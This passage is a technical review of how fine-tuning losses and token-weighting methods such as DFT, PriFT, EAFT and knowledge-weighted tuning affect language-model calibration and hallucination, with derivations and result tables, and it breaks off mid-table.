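Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 and "Sydney" 0.3, and has two equally likely ways of phrasing each. Its entropy is 1.30 nats, with 0.61 from the choice of answer and 0.69 from the choice of phrasing. If fine-tuning teaches it one standard phrasing, the entropy falls to 0.61, but its confidence in Canberra is still 0.7. Entropy also falls if confidence and accuracy both rise from 0.7 to 0.9 across a set of questions, and the model stays perfectly calibrated. It becomes overconfident only if its confidence rises by more than its accuracy.

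Some of the uncertainty that models lose in fine-tuning seems to concern wording. After controlling for task, prompt and length, Cheng and colleagues found that the relationship between entropy per token and differences in meaning was almost three times as strong in fine-tuned models as in base models. Longer responses also tended to have more uncertainty per token in fine-tuned models, but usually had less in base models. Some of the fine-tuned models were aligned to human preferences, so the changes can't all be attributed to SFT.

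### Why the calibration results conflict

The studies start from different models. Qwen3 was very overconfident before SFT, so its calibration had a lot of room to improve. A pretrained model that is already well calibrated has little room to improve, so SFT can only leave its calibration about the same or make it worse. SFT may therefore improve calibration in some models and harm it in others, depending on how well calibrated they were to begin with.

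Studies also measure confidence in different ways, and the choice of measure can matter more than the training method. Xie and colleagues tested GLM-4 9B, another open chat model, without further training. Its ECE was 0.025 on CommonsenseQA, where they used the probability of the chosen label, and 0.315 on TriviaQA, where the model judged its own answers.

Answer format affects what SFT trains directly. When the answer is a single letter, SFT applies log loss to the same probability that ECE measures. With free-form answers, it trains one wording at a time, and the probability of the whole answer improves only indirectly, if the mechanism that Nakkiran and colleagues propose works. The good results that Xie and colleagues report for mathematics and trivia depended on training data that included the model's own answers, labelled right or wrong, which ordinary SFT data do not contain. These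 labels trained the model directly on the judgement that they later tested.

Test questions unlike the training data make overconfidence worse when a model is already close to certain. After training on OpenBookQA, Wang and colleagues' Llama 3 8B had an ECE of 0.112 on that set, 0.180 on ARC-Challenge and 0.234 on psychology questions. Its accuracy was 84.8% on OpenBookQA and 73.5% on the psychology questions, but its implied confidence was about 96% to 97% on both. The Qwen3 models in the other study remained fairly well calibrated on data sets they had not trained on, so unfamiliar questions alone do not produce overconfidence.

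OpenBookQA allows a rough comparison of the two sides. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 4,452 OpenBookQA questions, and it reached 90.6% accuracy with an ECE of 0.085. Yaldiz and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 500 CommonsenseQA questions, and it reached 91.8% accuracy on OpenBookQA with an ECE of 0.043. The second model had about half the calibration error, even though it wasn't trained on OpenBookQA. The answer format and test set can't explain the difference, because both were chat models choosing a single option on the same dataset. The amount of training is a strong candidate, but the comparison isn't conclusive because the model versions and training settings also differ.

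Xie and colleagues' training run is consistent with this. It had 1,600 steps of 32 examples from a pool of 35,000, or about one and a half passes through the data, so the model had little chance to memorise answers. On some tasks it ended up slightly underconfident. In one group of answers to HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, its confidence was 81% and its accuracy was 90%.

Together, the results suggest that a short run of SFT on a fair sample of questions makes an overconfident model's confidence more accurate, while long training or a biased sample makes confidence less accurate. To test this directly, researchers could train one pretrained model and its chat version on the same data and report ECE after every pass, for both single-label and free-form answers.

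These experiments provide little evidence about the effect of token weights. They produced both good and bad calibration under the same standard loss, so equal weighting is not enough to cause overconfidence. Wang and colleagues' models also became overconfident when the whole training answer was one letter, with no extra wording to take weight away from the facts.

### Familiar data, unfamiliar data and two kinds of error

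Wang and colleagues' finding and the earlier evidence that unfamiliar training facts increase hallucination can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Hallucination studies count false answers, while ECE compares the rate of false answers with the model's confidence.

Suppose that training on familiar questions gives a model 85% accuracy with an average confidence of 97%, and training on unfamiliar questions gives it 75% accuracy with an average confidence of 77%. If both models are overconfident at every confidence level, ECE is 0.12 for the first and 0.02 for the second. The second model is much better calibrated but makes ten more errors per hundred answers. Which model is more useful depends on whether the user sees the probabilities or only the text.

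The blind-guess account of hallucination predicts the second model's combination of calibrated probabilities and frequent false statements.

The findings on accuracy are harder to reconcile. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy improved as they removed known questions from the training data, whereas Gekhman and colleagues found that training on unknown facts lowered it. Timing may explain much of the difference, since Gekhman and colleagues saw accuracy fall mainly after the model had memorised the unknown facts. The multiple-choice format may also matter, because correcting a wrong preference among four listed options can teach the model something general about the task, unlike learning an isolated date of birth.

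The benefit of unfamiliar data for calibration probably also depends on stopping training early, because once the model has memorised the unfamiliar answers, further training on them can inflate its confidence on new questions too.

The two findings support opposite choices about training data. Leaving out facts that the model doesn't know reduces false statements, but it also removes the questions that the model would have answered wrongly. If nothing else is done, the model trains mostly on questions where its first choice was already right, and the loss doesn't penalise high confidence. Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" keeps those questions in the training set, so the loss still penalises a confident answer to them.

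## Weighting tokens by the model's own probability or entropy

The calibration experiments described so far weighted all tokens equally. Several recent methods instead compute each token's weight from a model's own predictions. Some give more weight to tokens that already have high probability under the model, and others to positions where its predictions have high entropy. Their developers mostly want to improve accuracy or reduce forgetting, but the weights can also change the probabilities the model learns.

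### The best prediction under token weights

Suppose the training answers cover many painters whom the model knows nothing about and can't tell apart. After "She was born in", the answers continue with Paris 60% of the time, Lyon 30% and Nice 10%. Call these shares $p_{\text{data}}(v)$. If each example with next token $v$ has weight $w(v)$, the average loss at this position is

$$-\sum_v p_{\text{data}}(v)\,w(v)\log p(v)$$

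The products $p_{\text{data}}(v)\,w(v)$ need not add up to one, but dividing them by their sum gives a probability distribution. Up to a constant factor, the expression is then ordinary log loss for a source that produces tokens with those probabilities. Log loss is strictly proper, so the best prediction is that distribution:

$$p^*(v) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(v)\,w(v)}{\sum_u p_{\text{data}}(u)\,w(u)}$$

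A context-only weight depends on the text so far and not on which token comes next. It has the same value for all three cities, so it cancels, and the best prediction is still 60%, 30% and 10%. A target-dependent weight changes with the token in the training answer, and this changes the best prediction. If Paris has weight 2 and the other cities weight 1, the best prediction for Paris rises from 60% to 75%. The earlier results for short refusals under sequence averaging and for rare names under TF-IDF weighting are both cases of this formula.

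*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* points out that a nonnegative weight can shrink or enlarge the update towards a target token but can't reverse it. Every example with Lyon as the target still pushes the model towards Lyon. Target-dependent weights move the optimum because they change the balance between competing updates.

Weights that depend only on the context mainly change which contexts the model learns fastest. They leave the optimum unchanged only if the model can fit each context separately. Suppose a small model has to give the same prediction in two equally common contexts, and a certain token comes next 90% of the time in the first and 10% of the time in the second. With equal weights, the best shared prediction for that token is 0.50. If the second context has a tenth of the first's weight, the best shared prediction is 0.83. A short training run can lead to similar compromises.

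### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, introduced Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which multiplies each token's loss by the probability that the current model gives that token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_t \text{sg}\bigl[p_\theta(y_t)\bigr]\,\log p_\theta(y_t)$$

The stop-gradient operator sg makes training treat the weight as a constant. Wu and colleagues derive the weight from reinforcement learning. They show that the SFT gradient equals that of a model which samples its own responses and earns a reward only for reproducing the training answer exactly, with the reward divided by the probability of that answer. The division makes updates very large when the answer is improbable. DFT cancels the division by multiplying by the probability, token by token.

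The gradient of $\log p$ is the gradient of $p$ divided by $p$, so multiplying by $p$, as DFT does, leaves the gradient of $p$. DFT therefore trains the model in the same direction as a loss of $1-p$, the improper penalty discussed earlier. In the example, a model that gives the true shares has an average $p$ of 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, while a model that is certain of Paris has an average of 0.6. Like the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticise, this loss gives no credit for expressing uncertainty.

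The gradient also shows what happens to a model that starts with the true shares. A small DFT update changes the logit of token $v$ in proportion to

$$p(v)\,\bigl(p_{\text{data}}(v) - s\bigr), \qquad s = \sum_u p_{\text{data}}(u)\,p(u)$$

With $s$ = 0.46, the DFT update is +0.084 for Paris, −0.048 for Lyon and −0.036 for Nice. The SFT update, $p_{\text{data}}(v) - p(v)$, is zero for all three. DFT therefore moves a perfectly calibrated model away from calibration.

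Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning*, work out where this leads. If the weights stay fixed during one step and the step reaches its optimum, the new prediction is proportional to the old one times $p_{\text{data}}$. After $k$ steps,

$$p_k(v) \propto p_0(v)\,p_{\text{data}}(v)^k$$

| | Paris | Lyon | Nice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After 1 step | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
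| After 2 steps | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| After 3 steps | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

This concentration of probability on the few most likely tokens is called sharpening. After three steps, the model gives Paris a probability of 0.89 but would be right only 60% of the time. Hu and colleagues prove that the probability of the most common token tends to 1 if it is strictly more common than any other and the initial model gives it some probability. A model that already gives the true shares would reach 0.78 after a single step, so sharpening can harm calibration most in pretrained models that are well calibrated.

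The proof assumes that training reaches each optimum. Real training takes small steps and doesn't, but the gradient above points in the same direction without that assumption. The proof also needs contexts that recur with varied continuations. In a long answer, almost every context occurs only once, so its single continuation has a share of 100%, and SFT and DFT have the same endpoint but approach it at different speeds. For a target token at probability 0.02, the gradient on its logit has size 0.98 under SFT and 0.02 under DFT. Recurrence still matters in practice, because contexts that differ only in which painter they name are effectively the same context if the model doesn't distinguish the two painters.

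DFT could remove a useful warning sign on factual questions. When a model trained with SFT guesses about an unfamiliar painter, its guess can keep a low probability that matches its accuracy, and software can flag the answer. The same model trained with DFT would tend to name the most common city with near certainty.

Minority refusals would also disappear if nothing in the prompts shows which questions call for a refusal. Log loss keeps refusals at their rate in the data. If that rate is 20%, one optimal DFT step lowers the model's refusal rate to 6%, and further steps take it to zero. If the prompts do show which questions call for a refusal, the model eventually learns to refuse the right ones, but slowly, because DFT gives a first refusal token at probability 0.01 one hundredth of its SFT gradient.

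### Sharpening in trained models

Wu and colleagues compared the probabilities of training tokens before and after fine-tuning. SFT raised them fairly uniformly, with the largest effect on the least likely tokens. DFT produced two peaks, with more tokens at both the highest and the lowest probabilities. The tokens at the low end were generally connecting words and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas. Reinforcement learning methods produced the same pattern, but much more weakly. Wu and colleagues think it is healthy to neglect connecting words because these words carry little meaning. Neglecting them may well not harm the facts in an answer, but DFT also neglects facts that the model considers improbable.

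On Natural Questions, a factual test built from real search queries, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. Wu and colleagues explain that DFT reinforces what the model already believes, which helps little when the model lacks the facts. DFT might also make the model hallucinate less on unfamiliar questions, because it largely ignores facts the model doesn't know, but they didn't test this.

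In *PriFT*, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) show that DFT creates a feedback loop. A likely token gets a large weight, so training makes it likelier, which increases its weight further. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with DFT on 10,000 medical exam questions and sorted the answer tokens from 64 held-out examples into five groups by their probability before training. During training, the median probability rose almost to 1 in the groups that started high and fell towards 0 in the lowest group. The groups also diverged under SFT, but less.

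Hu and colleagues found that DFT quickly raised the model's top probability and lowered its entropy during training, while SFT left the predictions comparatively spread out. Wang and colleagues likewise found that DFT left a large fraction of tokens with almost no entropy.

These measurements agree with the mathematics, but they don't establish overconfidence, because none of them compares confidence with accuracy. The main experiments in these papers report accuracy, token probabilities, entropy or distance from the original model, but not ECE. The case that DFT harms calibration therefore rests on a derivation and signs of sharpening.

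### Weights from a frozen copy of the model

Wang and colleagues break the feedback loop by computing the token weights from the model as it was before fine-tuning, so the weights don't change during training. Their simplest version, PriFT-prob, uses DFT's formula with the frozen model's probability in place of the current model's.

Hu and colleagues prove that such fixed weights have a fixed optimum, proportional to the product of $p_{\text{data}}$ and the frozen model's probability, which still isn't the true distribution. If the frozen model already gives the three cities their true shares, the best prediction under PriFT-prob is 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. DFT would reach the same probabilities after one optimal step. PriFT-prob stops there, so the model is overconfident but not certain.

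That overconfidence can in principle be reversed. The trained model's log probabilities are the sum of the data's and the frozen model's, up to a constant, so subtracting the frozen model's log probabilities recovers the true shares. This works only if training has reached its optimum, and it requires keeping both models. This kind of correction can't recover the shares from a model at DFT's endpoint, because every alternative there has a probability of zero.

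The table applies several weighting rules to the three cities. The formulas for the methods other than SFT and PriFT come from Wang and colleagues' comparison of earlier work. The predictions follow from the optimum derived above. Both the current and the frozen model start by giving the cities their true shares of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. $H$ is the entropy of the current model's prediction.

| Method | Token weight | After one optimal step | After many steps |
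|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| EAFT | $H$ of the 20 likeliest tokens, divided by $\ln 20$ | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| DFT | $p$ | 0.78, 0.20, 0.02 | 1, 0, 0 |
| TALR, with $\tau = 2$ and no floor | $p^{1/\tau}$, with a lower limit | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.78, 0.20, 0.02 |
| ProFit, with a threshold of 0.2 | 1 if $p$ reaches the threshold, otherwise 0 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 |
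| IDFT | $p^{\exp(-\phi)}$, where $\phi = \log p + H$ | 0.88, 0.12, 0.00 | 1, 0, 0 |
| PriFT-prob | $p$ from the frozen model | 0.78, 0.20, 0.02 | 0.78, 0.20, 0.02 |
| PriFT-mass | 1 or 0, from the frozen model's ranking | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

Anchored SFT (ASFT) uses DFT's weight and adds a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, so the prediction it converges to depends on the penalty's strength. If the penalty is $\lambda\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)$, where $p_0$ is the pretrained prediction, the best prediction is proportional to $p_0(v)\,e^{p_{\text{data}}(v)/\lambda}$. Paris then gets a probability of 0.68 with $\lambda$ = 1 and 0.97 with $\lambda$ = 0.1, so the prediction still sharpens, although the penalty keeps it from becoming completely certain.

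*Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) also combines probability and entropy to weight tokens. The "calibration" in its title refers to these two training signals, not to the model's confidence in its answers, and is meant to stabilize training and improve reasoning.

PriFT-mass adds up the frozen model's probabilities for the target token and every token that is no more likely, and keeps the target only if the total is at least 0.5. Wang and colleagues designed it so that the top token in a flat distribution counts as much as the top token in a sharp one. In the example, the totals are 1.0 for Paris, 0.4 for Lyon and 0.1 for Nice. Only the Paris examples are kept, so the model minimizes its loss by predicting Paris with certainty. Freezing the token weights therefore doesn't by itself protect calibration, although it prevents feedback.

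Both versions of PriFT left more variety in the model's responses than DFT did. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for one epoch on 100,000 mathematics problems and sampled 16 responses to each test problem.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once in 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 21.0% | 64.1% |
| SFT | 23.5% | 55.5% |
| DFT | 35.9% | 53.9% |
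| ASFT | 35.9% | 60.9% |
| PriFT-prob | 39.7% | 68.6% |
| PriFT-mass | 40.7% | 69.6% |

DFT raised average accuracy, but the trained model solved fewer different problems than the original, as one would expect if its samples had become more alike. PriFT-mass raised both average accuracy and the number of different problems solved, so one epoch evidently leaves the model far less certain than the table of weights shows. Most contexts in a mathematical derivation also occur only once, unlike those in the three-city example.

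A frozen copy helps only if it is a copy of the original model. Wang and colleagues found that the token weights were much less useful when they trained the reference model with DFT before freezing it, even on only 2,000 examples.

Hu and colleagues' own method, Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning (SPFT), shows the frozen model the correct final answer before it computes the weights. By Bayes' rule, this multiplies the ordinary weight of a token by

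$$\frac{p_0(\text{final answer} \mid \text{text up to and including the token})}{p_0(\text{final answer} \mid \text{text before the token})}$$

SPFT gives more weight to steps that make the correct answer more likely and less weight to steps that lead away from it. The model being trained never receives the answer. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SPFT reached an average accuracy of 42.7%, compared with 38.7% for PriFT and 35.9% for DFT. The SPFT model's top probability and entropy were between those of the SFT and DFT models.

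Hu and colleagues tested SPFT only on mathematics and code. It would probably work less well on factual questions. If a frozen model's context includes the statement that a painter was born in Lyon, the model will give "Lyon" a probability near 1, whether or not it could recall the birthplace without that context. The tokens of an unfamiliar fact would then get almost the same weight as in SFT, and the method would no longer separate facts the model can recall from facts it can't.

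### Weighting by entropy

A target token can have low probability because the model spreads probability over many tokens or because it concentrates probability on a different one. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, use entropy to distinguish these cases. They call a token with low probability and low entropy a "confident conflict". Their method, EAFT, weights each position by the entropy of the model's 20 most likely tokens, divided by $\ln 20$ so that the weight lies between 0 and 1.

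Suppose the model gives one rival token a probability of 0.98 and the target 0.02. The entropy is 0.098 and the weight is 0.03. If the model instead spreads its probability evenly over 20 tokens, including the target, the weight is 1. DFT would give the targets similar weights in the two cases, 0.02 and 0.05.

EAFT's weight is based on entropy, which depends on the context but not on which token the training answer contains, so the optimum stays at the true distribution. This holds only if training treats the weight as a constant, which the printed loss doesn't specify. If gradients also passed through the entropy, the model could lower the loss just by becoming certain, because the weight would fall to zero.

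In a pilot experiment, Diao and colleagues masked tokens in the bottom 15% for both entropy and probability, which nearly eliminated forgetting on their tests. The entropy weight resembles a softer version of this mask but affects calibration very differently, because only the mask depends on the target's probability. Suppose the model gives a token a probability of 0.95, but the token actually follows 80% of the time. If the mask removes the other 20% of examples as conflicts, the prediction that minimizes the training loss becomes 1. The entropy weight scales down agreeing and disagreeing examples by the same factor, so that prediction remains 0.8.

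Diao and colleagues trained several chat models on 19,000 mathematics answers written by a larger model, all with the right result. The table gives averages for Qwen3 4B on three mathematics tests and three general tests.

| Qwen3 4B | Mathematics | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 68.3 | 81.1 |
| SFT | 69.4 | 76.5 |
| DFT | 63.5 | 78.1 |
| EAFT | 69.3 | 80.1 |

Models trained with EAFT learned as much as those trained with SFT and forgot less. The EAFT paper attributes this to conflicts producing very large gradients while uncertain positions produce small ones, but the difference is modest at the logits. In the example above, the logit gradient has a length of 1.39 for the conflict and 0.97 for the even spread. The forgetting may instead occur because conflicting updates overwrite what the shared parameters already encode. When Wang and colleagues tested EAFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B,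 it performed similarly to SFT, with 23.1% average accuracy and 56.8% of problems solved at least once, as one would expect from a method that leaves the optimum in place.

Calibration can still be poor after a short run, even if the optimum is unchanged. Under EAFT, a model learns slowly wherever it is confident, including where it is wrong, and Diao and colleagues acknowledge that the method can leave such errors uncorrected. EAFT also gives more weight to unfamiliar facts. The three-city prediction has an entropy of 0.90 and therefore a weight of 0.30, about nine times the weight of a fact to which the model assigns a probability of 0.98. EAFT therefore emphasises the wrong tokens if training on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to answer when it should abstain.

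### Small gradients without sharpening

The plain probability and log loss belong to one family of losses. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, define it as

$$f_\alpha(p) = \frac{1-p^\alpha}{\alpha}$$

which approaches log loss as $\alpha$ approaches 0 and equals $1-p$ at $\alpha$ = 1. The gradient on the target token's logit has size $p^\alpha(1-p)$, so a larger $\alpha$ reduces the influence of improbable tokens. For $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, minimising the average loss gives

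$$p^*(v) \propto p_{\text{data}}(v)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

The best prediction for Paris is 0.63 with $\alpha$ = 0.1, 0.78 with $\alpha$ = 0.5, and 1 with $\alpha$ of 1 or more. For $\alpha$ below 1, the weighting has the same effect as dividing the logits by $1-\alpha$, so a single temperature adjustment after training could undo it.

TALR's weight of $p^{1/\tau}$ gives the same gradient as this loss with $\alpha = 1/\tau$, apart from the weight's lower limit. With $\tau = 2$, the weights change throughout training, but the sharpening stops at 0.78. This qualifies Hu and colleagues' suggestion that other methods with changing weights may sharpen similarly to DFT.

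No loss in this family other than log loss is strictly proper. Li and colleagues cite the classical result that log loss is the only strictly proper score that looks solely at the probability of the token that occurred. Any other loss based on that one number therefore gives up the guarantee of calibration. Losses that look at the whole distribution can keep it, and two standard ones from forecasting are the Brier loss and the spherical loss:

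$$\text{Brier} = 1 - 2p(y) + \sum_v p(v)^2, \qquad \text{Spherical} = 1 - \frac{p(y)}{\sqrt{\sum_v p(v)^2}}$$

Apart from constants, the Brier loss is DFT's $1-p$ plus a penalty for concentrating probability. The table compares the average losses in the three-city example. The last column gives the size of the gradient on the target token's logit when the target has probability 0.02 and one other token has 0.98.

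| Loss | True shares | Certain of Paris | Gradient at $p$ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.90 | infinite | 0.98 |
| $1-p$, as in DFT | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Brier | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Spherical | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

The Brier and spherical losses also shrink the gradient for very unlikely targets, but both are lowest when the model's probabilities match the true shares. A developer can therefore limit the influence of improbable tokens without sharpening the model's distribution. It is unclear whether these losses would match DFT's accuracy. Fine-tuning one model with DFT and with the Brier loss on the same data would help show whether DFT's gains come from smaller gradients or from sharpening.

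### When each loss gives better accuracy

Li and colleagues compared log loss with plain probability as training objectives on tasks that were very familiar, partly familiar or barely familiar to the models. They measured familiarity by the average probability that a model gave the training tokens before fine-tuning. In the puzzles in the table, the model must read words drawn in large letters made of text characters.

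| Task and model | Average probability before training | Accuracy with log loss | Accuracy with $1-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.7% | 36.5% |
| Medicine, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 47.2% | 45.9% |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | 35.2% | 0.0% |

Training on the plain probability did much better than log loss on mathematics, about equally well on medicine, and failed completely on the puzzles. When a target's probability is near zero, its gradient under this objective is also near zero, so the model can't start learning. Log loss also did better in seven languages that the models barely knew, where Llama 3.1 8B scored 16.1% with log loss and 11.5% with the plain probability. On mathematics, keeping log loss but ignoring tokens with a probability below 0.2 reached 38.2%, so most of the plain probability's advantage seems to come from leaving out improbable tokens.

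Training on the plain probability also worked better in larger models. After general instruction training, judges preferred the responses of the model trained this way 41% of the time at 3 billion parameters, 50% at 7 billion and 58% at 14 billion. The ranking of the two losses therefore depends on what the model already knows, and a result from mathematics is weak evidence about how they compare on questions about obscure facts.

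The gains on mathematics may also come partly from how the papers sample responses. Wu and colleagues, and Li and colleagues, sample at temperature 1, which follows the model's probabilities exactly. If a solution has 20 critical steps and the model takes the right one with probability 0.95 each time, it completes the solution 36% of the time. Sharpening the model's distribution so that this probability rises to 0.99 increases the completion rate to 82% without teaching the model anything new. Sampling from the SFT model at a lower temperature would have a similar effect without further training. Hu and colleagues sample at temperature 0.7 and drop the least likely tokens, and they find a much smaller advantage for DFT.

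| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics tests | Before | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, temperature 1 | 21.3% | 23.6% | 37.2% |
| Hu and colleagues, temperature 0.7 | 33.7% | 33.9% | 35.9% |
| Hu and colleagues, majority vote of eight responses | 44.1% | 42.2% | 38.0% |

The model without fine-tuning also scored 12 points higher in Hu and colleagues' tests, so the testing method makes a large difference. DFT's lead over SFT fell from 13.5 points to about 2, and SFT scored higher when the answer was chosen by a vote among eight responses. With voting, DFT also scored lower than SFT on two of the other three models they tested, but higher on Qwen3 8B. These results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because Hu and colleagues used a tenth of the training data and a lower learning rate. Sampling can't explain everything either. In Li and colleagues' experiments,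 training on the plain probability scored 77.8% on coding tests, compared with 74.7% for log loss. SFT and DFT may differ in which answer they favour as well as how strongly they favour it.

The votes also provide weak evidence about calibration. If DFT makes responses agree more while the majority is right less often, confidence measured by agreement must become less accurate. Hu and colleagues report how often the majority was right but not how large the majorities were. Reanalyzing the same responses could provide those sizes.

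Noisy training answers are another possible reason to distrust improbable tokens. On OpenBookQA, Li and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-14B reached 95.0% accuracy when trained with log loss and 93.4% with the plain probability as the objective. After they altered what they describe as a small number of training labels, accuracy with log loss fell to 27.0%, close to guessing among four options, while the plain probability still gave 91.6%. The optimum under log loss can't explain this drop. If 20% of the labels were random, the best prediction would still give the right option a probability of about 0.85, so choosing the likeliest option would still be right. The cause must be something else, such as the kind or amount of noise or an unstable training run. Where some labels are wrong, though, log loss should lower the model's confidence to reflect the share of wrong labels, while the plain probability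 should leave it near 1.

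## Weighting examples and tokens by knowledge and factual support

DFT and related methods compute weights from token probabilities, so they can't distinguish an unfamiliar fact from unusual phrasing. Other researchers base the weights on whether the model can answer the training question, or on whether evidence supports the training answer. In some experiments, they also keep the training answers the same and change only the weights, a comparison that the studies of unfamiliar facts lacked.

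### Lower weights for questions the model gets wrong

In *KaFT*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models on 10,178 multiple-choice medical exam questions. Before training, they gave the model each question with its options in ten different orders and sampled ten answers for each order. They sorted the questions into four equal groups by the share of right answers. The group with the fewest right answers got a weight of 0.1, the next group 0.5, and the other two groups 1.

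| Average accuracy on six medical tests | Equal weights | Worst group removed | KaFT weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 46.6% | 48.2% | 49.0% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 64.2% | 64.5% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.6% | 55.3% | 56.0% |
| Llama 3 3B | 47.2% | 47.0% | 48.3% |

The weights raised accuracy by 1.1 to 2.4 points over equal weights and did slightly better than removing the worst group. The gains may be slightly overstated, because Zhong and colleagues chose the weights 0.1 and 0.5 after comparing scores on the same medical benchmarks.

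In a separate run, Llama 3 8B fine-tuned only on the worst group got 25% to 29% of test questions right, whether or not it could answer them before fine-tuning. Random guessing among four options gives 25%. Models fine-tuned on any other group got about 99% right on the questions they could answer most reliably beforehand. The model fine-tuned on the worst group therefore seems to have learned to guess at random even when it could have recalled the answer, which may explain why that group needs a low weight.

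Zhong and colleagues also report less hallucination, but they tested how well the model judges whether a given text contains false statements, not how often it makes false statements itself. They didn't measure calibration, and there is reason to expect KaFT's weights to harm it. One of their fine-tuned models scored 13%, 52%, 87% and 99% on the four groups of test questions, or 63% on average. The same scores average 82% when the groups are weighted as in KaFT. If a model couldn't tell the groups apart, the weighted loss would be lowest at a confidence of 82%, although only 63% of its answers would be right. A model that recognised each group perfectly would avoid this error, and real models fall in between.

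### Expressing doubt with equal weights

An older method, *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), teaches the model to express doubt while weighting every token equally. It asks the model each training question once, then keeps the training answer and adds "I am sure" if the model was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong.

They also tested a variant that sorts the questions without using correct answers. They sampled ten answers per question and marked the half of the questions with the most varied answers as unsure. They compared this variant with ordinary SFT on two question sets, using models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. ECE ranged from 0.02 to 0.21 with the variant and from 0.20 to 0.29 with ordinary SFT. For the 7-billion-parameter model on factual questions like those in training, ECE was 0.06 with the variant and 0.25 with ordinary SFT.

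Some of that improvement may come from measuring confidence differently. For ordinary SFT, confidence was the share of ten samples that agreed, while for the R-Tuning variant it was based on the probability of the words "I am sure". Even so, the results show that training answers can carry information about confidence without reweighting examples or tokens.

R-Tuning models refused 87% to 99% of questions that have no answer, while ordinary fine-tuned models refused at most 35%. These tests contained only unanswerable questions, so they couldn't measure how often the models refuse questions they could answer. R-Tuning labels each training question as sure or unsure from a single attempt, which makes the labels unreliable. If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, the question has a 40% chance of being labeled unsure.

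### Knowledge-Weighted Fine-Tuning

Knowledge-Weighted Fine-Tuning (KWT), introduced in *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), combines weights with expressions of doubt. The researchers sample five answers to each training question, each time with three different worked examples in the prompt. A second language model, Gemma 3 12B, judges whether each answer matches the correct one, and it agreed with a human annotator in about 94% of cases. The knowledge score is the share of right answers. If $k$ of the five are right, every token of the training answer gets the weight

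$$w = \frac{k+1}{6}$$

If none is right, the researchers also add a special IDK ("I don't know") token at the end of the correct answer. The minor painter's entry might then read "Lyon" followed by the IDK token. The fine-tuned model therefore gives its best guess and flags it as doubtful, rather than declining to answer.

They trained Llama 3.2 3B for three epochs on each of three question sets: HaluEval (general knowledge), MedQA (medicine) and SciQ (science). For R-Tuning, they replaced the words "I am unsure" with the same IDK token. An answer counts towards accuracy if its content is right, whether or not the model flags it.

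| | HaluEval | MedQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, SFT | 31.0% | 20.4% | 62.7% |
| Accuracy, R-Tuning | 30.3% | 19.7% | 64.6% |
| Accuracy, KWT | 29.8% | 18.5% | 62.6% |
| Right answers flagged, R-Tuning | 50.2% | 75.3% | 44.4% |
| Right answers flagged, KWT | 11.4% | 21.6% | 3.7% |
| Wrong answers flagged, R-Tuning | 89.5% | 89.6% | 73.7% |
| Wrong answers flagged, KWT | 56.1% | 51.1% | 22.2% |

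KWT made far fewer needless flags than R-Tuning and lost little accuracy. It scored 29.8% on HaluEval, against 31.0% for SFT, a difference that could easily be chance in a test of 2,000 questions. But KWT also left many more wrong answers unflagged than R-Tuning did, flagging only 22% of them on SciQ.

With the same weights but no IDK token, average accuracy over the three sets was 39.2%, compared with 38.0% for SFT. This agrees with KaFT's finding that knowledge weights alone can raise accuracy slightly.

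The flags worked less well on questions about other subjects. On SelfAware, which mixes answerable questions with ones that have no known answer, the KWT model flagged 42% of the answerable questions and 16% of the unanswerable ones. Many of the unanswerable questions are philosophical or speculative, so they don't resemble the forgotten facts that the training data marked with IDK.

### What changes when only the weights change

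KWT differs from R-Tuning in both the knowledge score and the weights. To isolate the effect of the weights, the researchers trained three versions with the same answers and IDK tokens. One used KWT's usual familiarity weights, one used reversed weights, and one used uniform weights of 1.

| Right answers out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of HaluEval questions | 48% | 13% | 9% | 9% | 9% | 12% |
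| Familiarity weight | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 1 |
| Reversed weight | 1 | 5/6 | 4/6 | 3/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 |

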